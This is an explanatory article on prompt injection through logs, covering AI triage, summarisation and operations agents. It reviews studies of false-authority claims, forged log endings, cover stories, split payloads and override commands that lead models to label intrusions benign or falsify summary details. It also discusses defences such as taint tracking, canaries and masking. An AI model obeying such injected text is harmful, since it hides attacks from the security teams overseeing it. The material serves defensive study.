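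Most of the models in the two main studies are now old. GPT-4o was already more than a year old when Pasquini and colleagues first published their results in August 2025. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of AIOpsDoom or *LogJack* on the newest models. Some recent research on operations agents still uses older models. *TriFleetRCA* (2026), which plants a destructive repair in a runbook instead of a log, tests Qwen2.5-14B, a small model that an organisation can run on its own hardware. Companies that keep their logs in-house for privacy may well choose a model of that size, so results for weaker models remain relevant to them.

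General tests suggest that newer models resist injections better, but not equally well on every route. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly in the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. Logs fall into this second group. Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5 for resistance to prompt injection and for misuse of agents that write code or operate a computer.

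The newest evidence on repair advice is indirect. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the planted forum comment in 2026. In Xu and Wu's experiment with error messages, one misleading sentence about how to recover from an expired login cut GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 75% to 6%. That experiment involved no attack, and the advice was only unhelpful, so GPT-6 Astra may be more careful with a repair that looks dangerous. But AIOpsDoom's most successful repair was a downgrade to an older version, which may not look dangerous because engineers often downgrade for good reasons.

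## How are AI assistants for security analysts misled by the logs they read?

An attack through logs can do harm even when the AI system that reads them has no tools. Security teams use AI assistants to sort alerts, summarise logs and suggest responses. Even if an assistant can only give an opinion, a false "benign" verdict delays the response to a break-in. The two-model design, in which a model without tools reads the untrusted text, doesn't prevent this, because the attacker's target is the model's judgement.

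Attackers also write much of what these assistants read. When someone probes a website for SQL injection, the server logs the attempt, and the same request can carry an instruction for the assistant to ignore the attempt. *Poisoning the Watchtower* points out that delivering the instruction takes no extra effort, since the log records the attacker's traffic anyway. The security team can't simply delete the instruction, because it is evidence of the attack.

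The damage from a wrong verdict depends on what happens to the alert next. Detection software raises more alerts than people can read, so some teams let a model do the first sorting (triage). According to the prompt for such a model in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a "false positive" verdict closes the alert, possibly with no further human review. The model must therefore find evidence that the activity is harmless, and a lack of other signs of an attack is not enough. This rule is sensible, but an attacker can try to supply that evidence by writing an innocent explanation into the log.

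*Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) divides the route from logs to the model into three zones. Raw logs are untrusted, the software that collects them and raises alerts is semi-trusted, and the model is trusted but vulnerable. Gazani and colleagues consider the step from the alert to the model's context the most critical trust boundary, because the alerting software passes the attacker's text along without examining it.

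### Four kinds of injected text

*Poisoning the Watchtower*, from May 2026, measured how often such text changes an assistant's judgement. The attacker can send traffic to public services but has no account, can't alter the logs afterwards and doesn't know the assistant's prompt. The assistant was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

The researchers generated 200 artificial logs for each task. Of these, 120 showed attacks, such as password guessing or attempts to run commands on a server, and 80 were harmless. The researchers added a short text to one field of each malicious log, chosen at random from the fields an outsider could write. They tried four kinds of text:

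- A direct command told the model to ignore its instructions and classify the entry as benign.
- A false claim of authority, in the name of a security administrator or team leader, asserted that the entry was already approved.
- A forged log ending imitated the tag that closes a log and added a final verdict of "benign".
- A disguised command began with a label that made it look like encoded text.

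The assistant had to label each log as benign, suspicious or malicious, summarise it, or recommend a response. The researchers tested four versions of the assistant on each task. The undefended version received the log's fields as plain text. In the tagged version, each field had its own tags and the prompt warned that field values were untrusted data. Another version added a filter that replaced suspicious keywords. The last version used the tags and could output only one of a few labels or pre-written sentences.

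Direct commands never made the model label a malicious log benign, with or without defences. They succeeded slightly more often in the other tasks, reaching at most 15% in summaries. Disguised commands never succeeded. The table shows how often the other two kinds did. Each figure comes from 120 malicious logs, so the larger figures have a margin of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points.

| Task and injected text | No defence | Tags | Tags and keyword filter | Tags and fixed answers |
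|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, forged ending | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged ending | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, forged ending | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Across all tasks and all four kinds of text, the attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 17.3% with tags, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed answers. These averages understate the risk because they include two kinds of text that a sensible attacker would avoid: disguised commands, which never worked, and direct commands, which seldom did. For false authority and forged endings alone, the average fell from 50.5% without defences to 23.5% with fixed answers and 22.5% with the keyword filter.

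The study didn't test the logs without injected text, so it didn't directly measure how often gpt-4o-mini would have misjudged them anyway. The logs with disguised commands give a rough estimate, and the model labelled none of them benign. So it could recognise these attacks, and the injected text very probably caused the false labels in the table.

### Why summaries fared worst

Writing a summary involves more decisions than assigning a label, because the model must also select which evidence to include and how to express doubt. Injected text can influence any of these choices. In the undefended version, the forged ending corrupted 96% of summaries, yet by the researchers' count none of them contained an explicit "benign" verdict. Instead, the summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. Software that checks summaries for false "benign" verdicts would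 miss nearly all of these failures.

That count doesn't quite fit the paper's own example of a successful attack. The log contained an obvious SQL injection attempt and a forged ending, but the model's summary described routine traffic and used the word "benign".

The scoring also explains part of the gap between the 17% failure rate for labels and the 96% rate for summaries. The researchers counted a label as a failure only if it was "benign", but a summary could fail in several ways. For an analyst who reads only the summary, though, an omitted attack is as bad as a mislabelled one.

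A summary can also report an attack but get the facts wrong. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes three demonstrations by the security company's SpiderLabs team, each with a different, unnamed model. In one, a web request's user agent contained an instruction to change the request's source address in the summary and not to mention the change. The model followed the instruction. The same trick worked when the instruction was in the requested web address and, with another model, in the username of a failed remote login.

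For the third demonstration, the researcher used a failed Windows login. The documented limit for a username is 20 characters, but Windows recorded all 120 characters the researcher typed into the username field and another 120 in the domain field. Instructions in these fields made the model name a payroll computer as the source of the login and recommend investigating that false address. An attacker could use this to keep analysts busy with the payroll computer while the real attack continues elsewhere. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, Microsoft decided the long fields did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing.

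LevelBlue also warns that attackers could hide attacks or invent events, but its demonstrations only altered details of events that had happened. Each demonstration contains one log and one answer, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it works. LevelBlue's instructions worked even though they were fairly blunt, whereas blunt instructions mostly failed against gpt-4o-mini. This may be because the models differed, or because a model is less likely to reject a request to change one address than a request to drop its task.

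### Why fixed answers did not solve the problem

In Willison's two-model design, the model that reads untrusted text can answer with one of a fixed set of categories. This keeps injected instructions from reaching whatever reads the answer, but the answer can still be wrong. A wrong category is a nuisance when an email assistant misfiles a complaint, but it achieves the attacker's goal when a security assistant labels an intrusion benign.

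In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, restricting the model to fixed answers seemed to make one attack more effective. False claims of authority got a "benign" label 15% of the time with tags alone and 33% with tags and fixed answers, a difference too large to put down to chance. The researchers' explanation is that the restriction applies only after the model has read the claim, and that having few options then makes it choose "benign" more often. They didn't test this, and the permitted labels included "suspicious", which should have let the model express doubt.

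A test of forensic assistants, which help work out what an intruder did on a computer, seems to show the opposite. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima (2026) planted text in a scheduled task, an entry that makes Windows run a program at set times. The text was written as if by a security administrator and instructed the assistant to report that it had found no threat. Nakajima tried four models with four prompts, from formal to casual, and ran each combination 50 times.

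| Prompt | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, with a JSON answer | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual request | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

Nakajima credits the strict JSON format for the low rates in the first row, but that prompt differed from the others in more than format. It set out the steps of the review and asked for reasons and specific evidence, while the casual prompt asked for a one-sentence impression. The JSON prompt also included a sample answer with "suspicious" set to "true", so a model that stuck closely to the sample would report a threat. The results are good evidence that the analyst's wording matters a great deal, but they don't show that a fixed format protects an assistant when it has to give only a label.

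### LogInject and split payloads

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of logs. Its benchmark, LogInject-1.0, has 12,847 log entries, a fifth of which (2,569) contain injected text. The attacks aimed to conceal activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the assistant's output. The paper tested three models in production use. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most. The average is far above the 26.6% in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, but the two figures cover different aims and different mixtures of text, so comparing them doesn't show which models were weaker.

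LogInject also includes a technique called Context Stitching, which splits the attacker's text across several log entries. A filter that checks each entry separately processes only fragments, which a model can combine when it reads the entries together. Context Stitching attacks succeeded 76.4% of the time. Limiting the length of each value, as OpenClaw now does at 300 characters, has the same weakness, because the attacker can spread a longer text over several requests.

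Karanjai and colleagues then combined input filters, a stricter prompt and checks on the output. Together these reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving a success rate of 8.4%. Whether that is low enough depends on the attacker's aim, since planting a false alarm takes only one success. If every attempt has an independent 8.4% chance, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 58% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.916¹⁰). Repeating the same text would help the attacker less, because those attempts aren't independent.

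Concealing an intrusion is harder than changing one verdict, because one intrusion often sets off several alerts. Suppose it sets off ten, and the attacker needs the model to misjudge all of them. Even at the highest undefended success rate of 88.2%, and again assuming independence, the chance that all ten attempts succeed is only 28% (0.882¹⁰).

Gazani and colleagues built a similar defence and tested it on 20 poisoned alerts with Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. Rules matching known patterns stopped 3. A separate check, in which the model judged whether an alert contained an attack and whether its own answer was acceptable, stopped 18. That is much better than the commercial detectors in *LogJack*, which missed nearly every injection inside a log. But many of Gazani and colleagues' payloads were undisguised commands. All 20 alerts were also poisoned, so the test doesn't show how many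 harmless alerts the check would block.

### What artificial logs leave out

Researchers use artificial logs because companies rarely publish real ones and because they need to know which entries are malicious. Tests with these logs can show that a model is misled by certain kinds of text in controlled conditions. They are less useful for estimating how often an attack would work in a real company, where software may shorten or rearrange the text and the model reads it among many other records.

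Injected text can be much less likely to affect a summary when there are more other records. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested a summariser that searches a collection of logs and passes the most relevant excerpts to a model. The attacker hid text in a user-agent string to make the summary name the attacker's email address as the incident contact. Across 2,250 runs with five small open models, the attack succeeded 16.1% of the time. It succeeded in 60.4% of runs with 10 logs, one of them poisoned. With 100 logs, no version of the attack succeeded in more than 1.2% of runs.

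Some of those failures happened because the search never selected the poisoned log, so its text never reached the model. In other cases the model received the text but didn't follow it. With 50 logs and a single poisoned one, for example, the text reached the model in every run, but no attack succeeded. With 10 logs, repeating the text in several entries cut the success rate from 60.4% to 13.6%, perhaps because the models treated the repeated text as noise. With 50 logs, repeating it raised the rate from zero to 14%.

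In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, gpt-4o-mini judged each log separately, so it read the attacker's text without other records around it. The high success rates may therefore not carry over to an assistant that summarises a whole day's traffic. However, analysts often narrow a search to a few suspicious entries, and small organisations may have few entries in total. For this reason, Emerging Evaluations Project warns against treating a large volume of logs as a defence.

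The age of the model matters as well. *Poisoning the Watchtower* used the results of older studies to build a simulated analyst, which predicted that direct commands would suppress 92% of verdicts in the undefended version. The actual figure for gpt-4o-mini was 0%. The paper concludes that such simulators can suggest hypotheses but can't replace tests on current models. Its own figures come from one small model at one point in time, so they can't replace those tests either.

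Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, presented at the DEF CON security conference in 2026, catalogued which fields written by attackers survive on their way into a production log system. It then tested whether text in each field reaches and steers the agents that read the logs.

### Cover stories and newer models

The most recent test also suggests that plausible explanations work better than commands. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated the logs of a large technology company and had Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite triage them. Fixed commands, such as an order to classify an event as benign, almost never worked. They made Flash-Lite close one case and Gemini 4 none.

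Canale then used another model as an adaptive attacker. This model wrote text for fields that a real intruder controls, such as a program name, a command line, a user agent or the stated reason for a request. After each attempt it received only the verdict and could then revise the text. The attempts that worked were cover stories. One described a debugging program as authorised by an operations team for an urgent repair, and another gave a ticket number as a justification.

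| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any injected text | 19 | 4 |
| Share of the rest closed at the first attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Share of the rest closed after all attempts | 56% (eight attempts) | 17% (four attempts) |

Gemini 4 was clearly harder to manipulate, although the 17% represents only four of the remaining 24 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 37%. The attacker also knew which alerts had been closed, which security teams don't normally announce to outsiders. The first-attempt figures are therefore more realistic, unless the attacker can practise on a similar assistant.

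A warning to treat log fields as untrusted data doesn't help much against a cover story. Canale's models had such a warning, but a program's name and the reason for running it are data that the analyst needs the model to consider. To reject the story, the model would have to check whether the operations team authorised the repair, which it can't do from the log because the attacker wrote the relevant part.

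A model may recognise an attack and still accept an excuse for it. Wolf Solutions' *The Smarter the Model, the Easier to Fool*, a blog post from April 2026, describes a test of small models on 18 events. One model, sylink 32B, correctly identified an attempt to steal a server's password file and named the technique. It then rated the event as informational, with 95% confidence, as a comment in the attacker's text had requested. The test is too small to give reliable rates, but it fits the explanation in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a model given a false claim of authority still notices the evidence but weighs it differently.

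These assistants can also miss attacks when the logs contain no injected text. Canale tested this separately by giving the models the alerts for 39 attacks that the detection software had found. Flash-Lite closed every alert for 17 of the attacks (44%) and Gemini 4 did so for 12 (31%), which removed those attacks from the analysts' queue. Researchers who don't measure such mistakes can easily attribute them to the attacker.

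These rates come from a simulation with unusually complete records and far more attacks than a real company would see. When Canale ran the detection software on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the software detected the activity of a team playing the attackers only once within the permitted number of false alarms. The models' results on simulated alerts may similarly overstate how well they would do on real ones.

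Canale also tested the cover stories on a complete system, in which the riskiest alerts went straight to people and Gemini 4 judged only the rest. The attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. In two of the seven, Gemini 4 closed the alert that contained the cover story, but the same attack had set off another alert that the attacker's text could not reach. With only seven attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 41%. In three new simulations of the same system, without any injected text, Gemini 4 dismissed 4 of the 23 attacks it was left to judge.

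## How can a team find these paths?

Besides Canale's triage model, other programs may read a company's logs to summarise them, index them for search or turn them into training examples, and the people who run the log store may not know about all of these programs. A team looking for paths from outsiders to its privileged models can start by listing them. It then adds the telemetry to its diagram of how data moves through the system, marks the places where outsiders can write, and traces the data from there to see whether it reaches anything that can take actions. Finally, it sends harmless test strings through the running system, because diagrams are usually incomplete.

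### List every reader

Developers have to configure what an application writes to its logs, so that information is usually easy to find. Log readers are harder to list, because anyone with access to the log store can add one without changing the application. A team can look for them in places such as the accounts and keys that can read the store, scheduled exports, alert rules that forward records to another service, and outside products that receive their own copy of each error.

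For each reader, the team needs to know which fields it receives, what it can change, and where its output goes. A reader without tools still belongs on the list, because a more powerful component may later read what it wrote.

| Reader | What it does with the records | Where an outsider's text can go next |
|---|---|---|
| Operations agent | Diagnoses faults | Commands, tickets and configuration files |
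| Summariser | Writes incident or shift reports | Staff, and any agent that reads the reports |
| Evaluator | Scores or checks another model's stored conversations | Written comments, and the choice of examples for training |
| Search index | Stores passages for later retrieval | The prompt of any assistant that searches the index |
| Agent memory | Keeps notes on earlier tasks, including failures | Later tasks, perhaps for other users |
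| Training set | Supplies stored conversations as examples | The behaviour of a future model |
| Operator | Reads and copies records | The prompt of an assistant the operator trusts |

Teams can easily overlook evaluators because they add them for safety. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a security non-profit, recommends having a second model check whether an agent has strayed from its goals. That model has to read a record of the agent's work, which may include the text that led the agent astray. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, propose a monitor that reads raw prompts, retrieved documents and tool outputs, and uses a classifier to detect when text that should be data starts to look like instructions. An attacker can do little through a classifier that returns only a score, but an evaluator that writes a paragraph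 explaining its verdict can repeat the attacker's sentence in it.

Memory and training sets matter because they can outlast the log. A log store may delete a record after a few weeks, but by then an agent may have saved a note about it, or a training run may have used it. One record probably has little effect on a trained model, but the team can't undo that effect by deleting the record.

### Draw the telemetry into the diagram

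Diagrams of AI applications usually follow a request from the user to the answer. Zhang and colleagues divide this route into eight stages. The user submits a prompt, the software looks up the available tools, and it sends a combined prompt to the model, which may also consult a database or its memory. The model returns a plan, the software runs the chosen tools and assembles a final prompt, and the model writes an answer, which the software delivers. The workflow has no separate stage for telemetry, although almost every stage can produce some.

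To add it, the team asks what each component writes when it succeeds, when it fails, and when its debug mode is on. The team then draws arrows from the component to the record's store, from the store to each reader on the list, and from each reader to whatever that reader writes. Operators need arrows too, since they paste log lines into assistants. It helps to label the arrows with field names rather than just "logs", because the same record can contain a timestamp from the server and a username typed by a stranger.

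A team's diagram will be missing some connections because nobody remembers they exist. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording each time an agent's intermediate output becomes input to later reasoning or to a tool. They note that such reuse isn't malicious in itself but can spread an attack through the workflow. The team can compare these records with its diagram and add any missing connections.

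### Follow the outside text

The team next marks every outside source as tainted, including web forms, incoming email and request fields that outsiders control. Any component that receives unchecked data from a tainted component is also tainted.

The rule can be written as a short calculation. Let T₀ be the set of outside sources. In each round, add every component that receives an unchecked flow from a component already in the set:

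Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ ∪ {c : some d in Tₖ has an unchecked flow to c}

The calculation stops when a round adds nothing. With N components, it needs at most N rounds, since every round before the last adds at least one component. Loops in the diagram can't keep it running forever, because a component can join the set only once. A short program can do this calculation for a system with thousands of flows.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a check. A check counts only if ordinary software confirms that the value is in a form that can't hold a sentence, such as a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. A keyword filter, a length limit or a model's summary isn't enough. A value that passes can still be false, so a team that worries about branch steering should separately mark the values that an outsider can influence.

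Suppose an online shop handles refunds with a two-model system. A customer describes the problem in a web form. The quarantined model reads the description and returns an order number, which the controller accepts only if it consists of digits. The privileged planner receives the number, looks up the order and can issue a refund. Before each task, the planner loads a configuration note where staff keep practical advice, such as which warehouse handles returns this month. The table doesn't list the controller separately because it carries data along these flows.

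| Flow | Check | Receiver under the taint rule |
|---|---|---|
| Web form to quarantined model | None | Tainted |
| Quarantined model to planner | Digits only | Clean |
| Staff to configuration note | None needed | Clean |
| Configuration note to planner | None | Clean |

The planner looks isolated. It has two inputs, and one is a checked number while the other is a note written by colleagues.

This diagram leaves out what happens when the quarantined model returns something other than digits. The controller then raises an exception that quotes the rejected answer, and the exception goes into the error log. Every night an operations agent reads the log and tries to prevent the most common errors. It can't issue refunds, but it can edit the configuration note to help the planner avoid those errors the next day.

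| Flow | Check | Receiver under the taint rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantined model to error log, in an exception | None | Tainted |
| Error log to operations agent | None | Tainted |
| Operations agent to configuration note | None | Tainted |
| Configuration note to planner | None | Tainted |

A customer can therefore fill in the form so that the quarantined model returns a false explanation of a failure and a recommended change to the refund procedure. The check rejects the answer, but it stays in the log. The agent then writes the recommendation into the note, and the planner reads it the next morning. The flow from the note to the planner was already in the first diagram, and it became dangerous only because the team added the flows that lead to it.

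A review of permissions would probably miss this path, because the planner can't read the log and the operations agent can't issue refunds. Searching the note for the customer's exact words might not find it either, since agents often rephrase a planted diagnosis and add their own details. The note also applies to every later refund until somebody corrects it, even if the log store has deleted the original error.

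The rule tends to mark too much. One username from a stranger is enough to taint a log store, so almost every component that reads logs will be tainted too. The team can sort the tainted components by what they can do and begin with those that spend money, change permissions or edit text that another model loads. A mark shows only that untrusted text could reach a component, not that the model would follow it.

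### Would a standard framework find the refund path?

In STRIDE, a long-established method of threat modelling, a team goes through a diagram of its system and looks for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The team has to supply the components itself, so it can find the refund path only if it has drawn the log and its readers. Even then, the categories fit awkwardly. Logs usually come up under repudiation, because somebody can deny an action if the record is missing. They can also come up under tampering, but nobody tampers with the shop's log, which correctly records what the quarantined model returned. Elevation of privilege fits best, since a customer gains influence over refunds, but a reviewer would have to know that a sentence in an error message can do that.

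OWASP notes that methods such as STRIDE come from traditional software security and need to be extended for AI. It points to MAESTRO, an extension that examines an agent system layer by layer, but its own guide doesn't follow a particular method. The guide lists 17 threats and relates them to a reference architecture that includes the application, its inputs, its models and tools, long-term memory, and other data sources such as vector databases. The architecture has no telemetry store, even though one of the guide's examples of cooperating agents depends on telemetry. In that example, one agent monitors performance and another rolls back software releases in response to feedback from the system.

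Logs mostly appear in the guide as a defence. Its "Repudiation & Untraceability" threat concerns agents whose actions leave too few records, and the remedies include cryptographically signed, immutable logs. A signature shows that a record hasn't changed since the software wrote it, so it also protects any attacker's text that was in the record from the start.

One scenario in the guide is closer to the refund path. An attacker introduces false product details into a sales agent's answers, which build up in the agent's memory and logs and make later answers worse. The guide also covers malicious instructions in a tool's output, which would include a log that an agent opens with a tool. A team that already suspects its logs can find relevant advice there, but none of the guide's six questions for sorting threats covers whether an agent reads operational records.

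ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the attack more directly, but not where the text is stored. Its entry *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* covers an attacker who puts text into a public application so that an AI system will read it later. The text may stay there for a long time and affect several users and tools. The entry applies to any public application that accepts text, which would include the shop's form. Its examples are email, shared documents, support tickets and text hidden in images, so a reader could easily conclude that the team should examine the ticket system but not the error log.

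Two related MITRE entries have the same gap. *Indirect* describes injection through a "separate data channel" and mentions databases and websites. *Triggered* describes planted text that takes effect when a user action or an event activates an agent. A burst of errors can activate an operations agent in a similar way. PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS data, lists telemetry logging as one of two mitigations for indirect injection because it can help identify unsafe prompts. A team that follows this advice stores more of the attacker's text, so it should add the new log to its diagram.

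Zhang and colleagues' table of 14 threat categories lists "telemetry tampering" under live data poisoning, next to manipulated feedback and poisoned content. But the word "tampering" may mislead a team into protecting the log only against people who alter it, when anyone who can cause an error can write to it.

Short lists of risks are less specific. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ten categories of the 2026 list, which include prompt injection, excessive agency and hidden context exposure. None is specific to telemetry. The refund path would fall under at least prompt injection and excessive agency. OWASP (2025) calls its separate list for agents a starting point. Either list is more useful once the team has diagrammed its logs.

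### Labels that follow the data

A diagram shows where data is supposed to go, while information-flow control, a branch of computer security, tracks where it goes as the program runs. It attaches a label to each value and works out the label of everything computed from that value. In one common scheme, a value can be marked U for untrusted, S for secret, both or neither. When a program combines two values, the result gets every mark that either of them had. The U mark is an integrity label, because it records whether an outsider could have influenced the value. The taint rule is a coarse version of this scheme that tracks only U, and only for whole components. Labels on individual values can mark a username as untrusted without also marking the server's timestamp beside it.

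*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. It defines the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language in which every value has a label and every step of a program passes the labels on. A conversation with a model also has a label, which combines the labels of all the messages sent in it. The model's reply gets the conversation's label, and if the reply is code, so does everything the code computes. If the shop's planner were written in this language and loaded a note marked U, its later commands in that conversation would also be marked U, and the refund tool could refuse them.

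A program can also clear a conversation or make a temporary copy of it, so a developer can write the two-model design in a few lines that copy the conversation, clear the copy, let the model read the email there, and return only the marked result.

The main theorem compares two runs of a program that start with the same trusted data but different untrusted data. It concerns only the parts of the result without a U mark. Since a model's replies are partly random, the theorem compares the probabilities of the possible results, written μ for one run and ν for the other. Some runs never produce a result, for instance because a policy check stops them, and d is the probability of that. Garby and colleagues prove that

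Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (d_μ + d_ν) / 2

where Δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If every run finishes, the right side is zero, so untrusted data can't affect the trusted results at all. If the runs fail to finish 2% and 4% of the time, Δ can be at most 0.03, so the differences across all the trusted outcomes add up to no more than 6 percentage points.

The proof uses a version of the program that replaces a calculation with an empty value as soon as it becomes untrusted. This version behaves the same way whatever the attacker supplies, because it never uses the attacker's data. It also produces each trusted result at least as often as the real program does. Two runs of the real program with different attacker input therefore have the same upper limits on the probabilities of their trusted results, which restricts how far apart those probabilities can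 be. The theorem holds for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and it doesn't assume that the model resists injections. The researchers checked it in Lean, and the interpreter that calls the model is part of the same verified code.

A useful agent sometimes has to act on outside data, so the language has a command, `endorse`, that removes the U mark. An `endorse` command corresponds to a checked flow in the diagram. In one example, a model sorts an email into one of a few categories, and the program endorses the category. A second theorem shows that endorsing a value can't cause secrets to leak, whatever the attacker supplies, but it doesn't show that the value is trustworthy.

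Garby and colleagues tested Randori, an agent written in the language, on simulated banking tasks with three models, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay a bill as described in a file, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent's plan endorsed the new contents. The same attack failed when the researchers removed the `endorse` command. A team using the taint rule should therefore review each checked flow separately, since a mistake there removes the mark from everything downstream.

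Labels can also get lost by accident. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL, the two-model system that writes its program before reading any data, treated a whole text string as trusted after an untrusted value was inserted into it. Many log messages are made by inserting a value from the request into fixed wording.

CaMeL also has a gap in how it handles errors. When a program fails, ordinary Python code outside the tracked part starts a new attempt. That attempt depends on error messages from the previous one but begins without any marks. CaMeL censors the messages because of this, but censoring gives no formal guarantee. Randori avoids the problem by testing and revising its program on simulated data until it works, so the errors used for revision contain no outside text.

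Flow tracking can only guarantee something about data while it is being tracked. The LLMbda theorems assume that all data sources are inside the program and that developers label them correctly. In the refund example, the exception would keep its U mark until the software wrote it to the log file. The operations agent is a separate program that reads the file as plain text, so the mark is lost unless the log format stores it or the agent's developer marks everything from the log as untrusted. To do that, the developer has to know that outsiders can write to the log, so a team that uses labels still needs the diagram.

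### Test with canaries

A team can find missing arrows by sending a canary into each input and searching for it everywhere else. AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues built against their own attack, starts with an automated search of this kind, and later masks the values it finds. The search has four steps:

1. A crawler lists the application's inputs, and the team can add any that it knows the crawler missed.
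2. The fuzzer from the attack sends its malformed requests again, with a canary in place of the payload.
3. The software collects the logs, metrics and traces from every part of the system and searches them for the canary, including copies with changed capitals or in base64, a common way of encoding data as text.
4. It derives a template for each kind of record that contains the canary, showing which parts an outsider controls.

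Structured records such as JSON separate their fields, so software can derive those templates directly. For less structured log lines, a language model writes a regular expression (a pattern for matching text). The model receives five copies of the line, each with the canary replaced by a different random string, because real attack text may contain characters that the canary lacks. The software tests whether the pattern matches all five copies and whether it extracts the outsider's value. If there is an error, the software returns it to the model, which tries again. Pasquini and colleagues still recommend checking the patterns by hand.

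The search produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. These are the kinds of record a team would have to protect. The count doesn't indicate how easy an application is to attack, since most attacks on HotelReservation succeeded even though it had the fewest templates.

Finding a canary in a log proves that a path exists, but not finding one proves much less, because the test may have missed an input. The crawler finds inputs by recording a browsing session, so it can't find a page that nobody visits or text that arrives by email. In structured data, the fuzzer changes only the top level, so it would miss a comment nested inside an order. It also changes existing headers only if the crawler's browser sent them.

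Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage because they can read the source code and add missing inputs. That is true for a careful team, but the tests of AIOpsShield don't measure how many inputs such a team would miss, because the same crawler and fuzzer were used for both the attacks and the search.

Some paths open only after a particular failure. In the refund example, a canary typed into the web form would probably not reach the error log, because the quarantined model would return only the order number. The team could replace that model with a test program that returns the canary instead. The check would then fail, and the canary would appear in the log inside the exception.

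Text is harder to trace once it has been changed. AIOpsShield looks for two simple variations, but software may also shorten a value, split it, or replace it with a hash, a short code computed from the text. A model that summarises a log will probably leave out a random string because it looks like noise. To test a model like this, the team could use a harmless invented fact, such as an unusual opening time for a warehouse that doesn't exist, and check whether it appears in the summary in any wording. In the refund example, the invented fact could show up in the configuration note even if the operations agent rewrote the sentence around it.

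AIOpsShield searches only the monitoring system, which is enough for its purpose but not for finding every component that reads untrusted content. A broader test would also search agent memories, search indexes, exported training data and the full prompts that each model receives. It would use a different canary for each input field. Pasquini and colleagues used one string throughout and note that it was often difficult to tell which request had produced a given record.

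The results also go out of date. AIOpsShield relies on the set of possible records being fixed and known before the agent starts work, but a developer can add a line of logging in any release, and an updated library can change its error messages. Someone can connect a new reader to an old log without changing the application. A team can repeat the canary test with each release, and review the list of readers whenever somebody gets access to the log store.

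Repeating the search on a live system creates a further risk because the model that writes the regular expressions also reads log records, so it belongs on the list of readers. Pasquini and colleagues consider this safe because the search runs before any outsider has used the application. A live system's log already holds visitors' text, so the repeat should run on a fresh copy of the system.

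## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A canary search lists the log fields that outsiders can write to. A team can then mask those fields, replacing their contents with neutral labels before a model reads the record. Masking stopped every attack in its one test on operations agents, but some jobs need the text it hides. Other defences let the model read the text but limit what it can do afterwards, so people have to do more of the repair work themselves.

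### How AIOpsShield masks a record

AIOpsShield sits between the monitoring system and the operations agent. Whenever the agent runs a command or requests telemetry, the software compares the output with the templates from its canary search. If a record matches a template, the software replaces each value that an outsider could have written with a placeholder. In an example from Pasquini and colleagues, a failed login has one planted repair in the username and another in the Referer header. The agent receives "User#12" and "Referrer_url#16" in those places, with the timestamp, the error and the developers' wording unchanged.

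The same value always gets the same label, even in later runs, so the agent can still see that one user caused forty errors without seeing what that user typed. The log store keeps the original record, so operators can read the full text.

AIOpsShield masks harmless usernames as well as malicious ones, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack, unlike the detectors that missed most of the AIOpsDoom payloads. In tests by Pasquini and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of their attacks on agents from 90% to zero.

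The researchers also tested whether masking made the agent worse at its job when no attack was under way. The Flash agent with GPT-4.1 attempted 12 tasks three times each, both with and without masking. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without masking and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

This is encouraging, but the test could have missed a real loss. The agent failed every run of five of the 12 tasks with or without masking, so masking couldn't have made those results worse. The 12 tasks also involve only two kinds of fault, a wrongly configured network port and an unregistered database user, and neither depends on what a visitor typed. A search page that crashes whenever a query contains an apostrophe would be a harder test, because masking would replace the query with a label such as "Query#7" and hide the apostrophe from the agent.

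### When masking fails

For AIOpsShield to work, the team must know every kind of record the application can produce, software must be able to separate values supplied by outsiders from the rest of the record, and the agent must rarely need those values.
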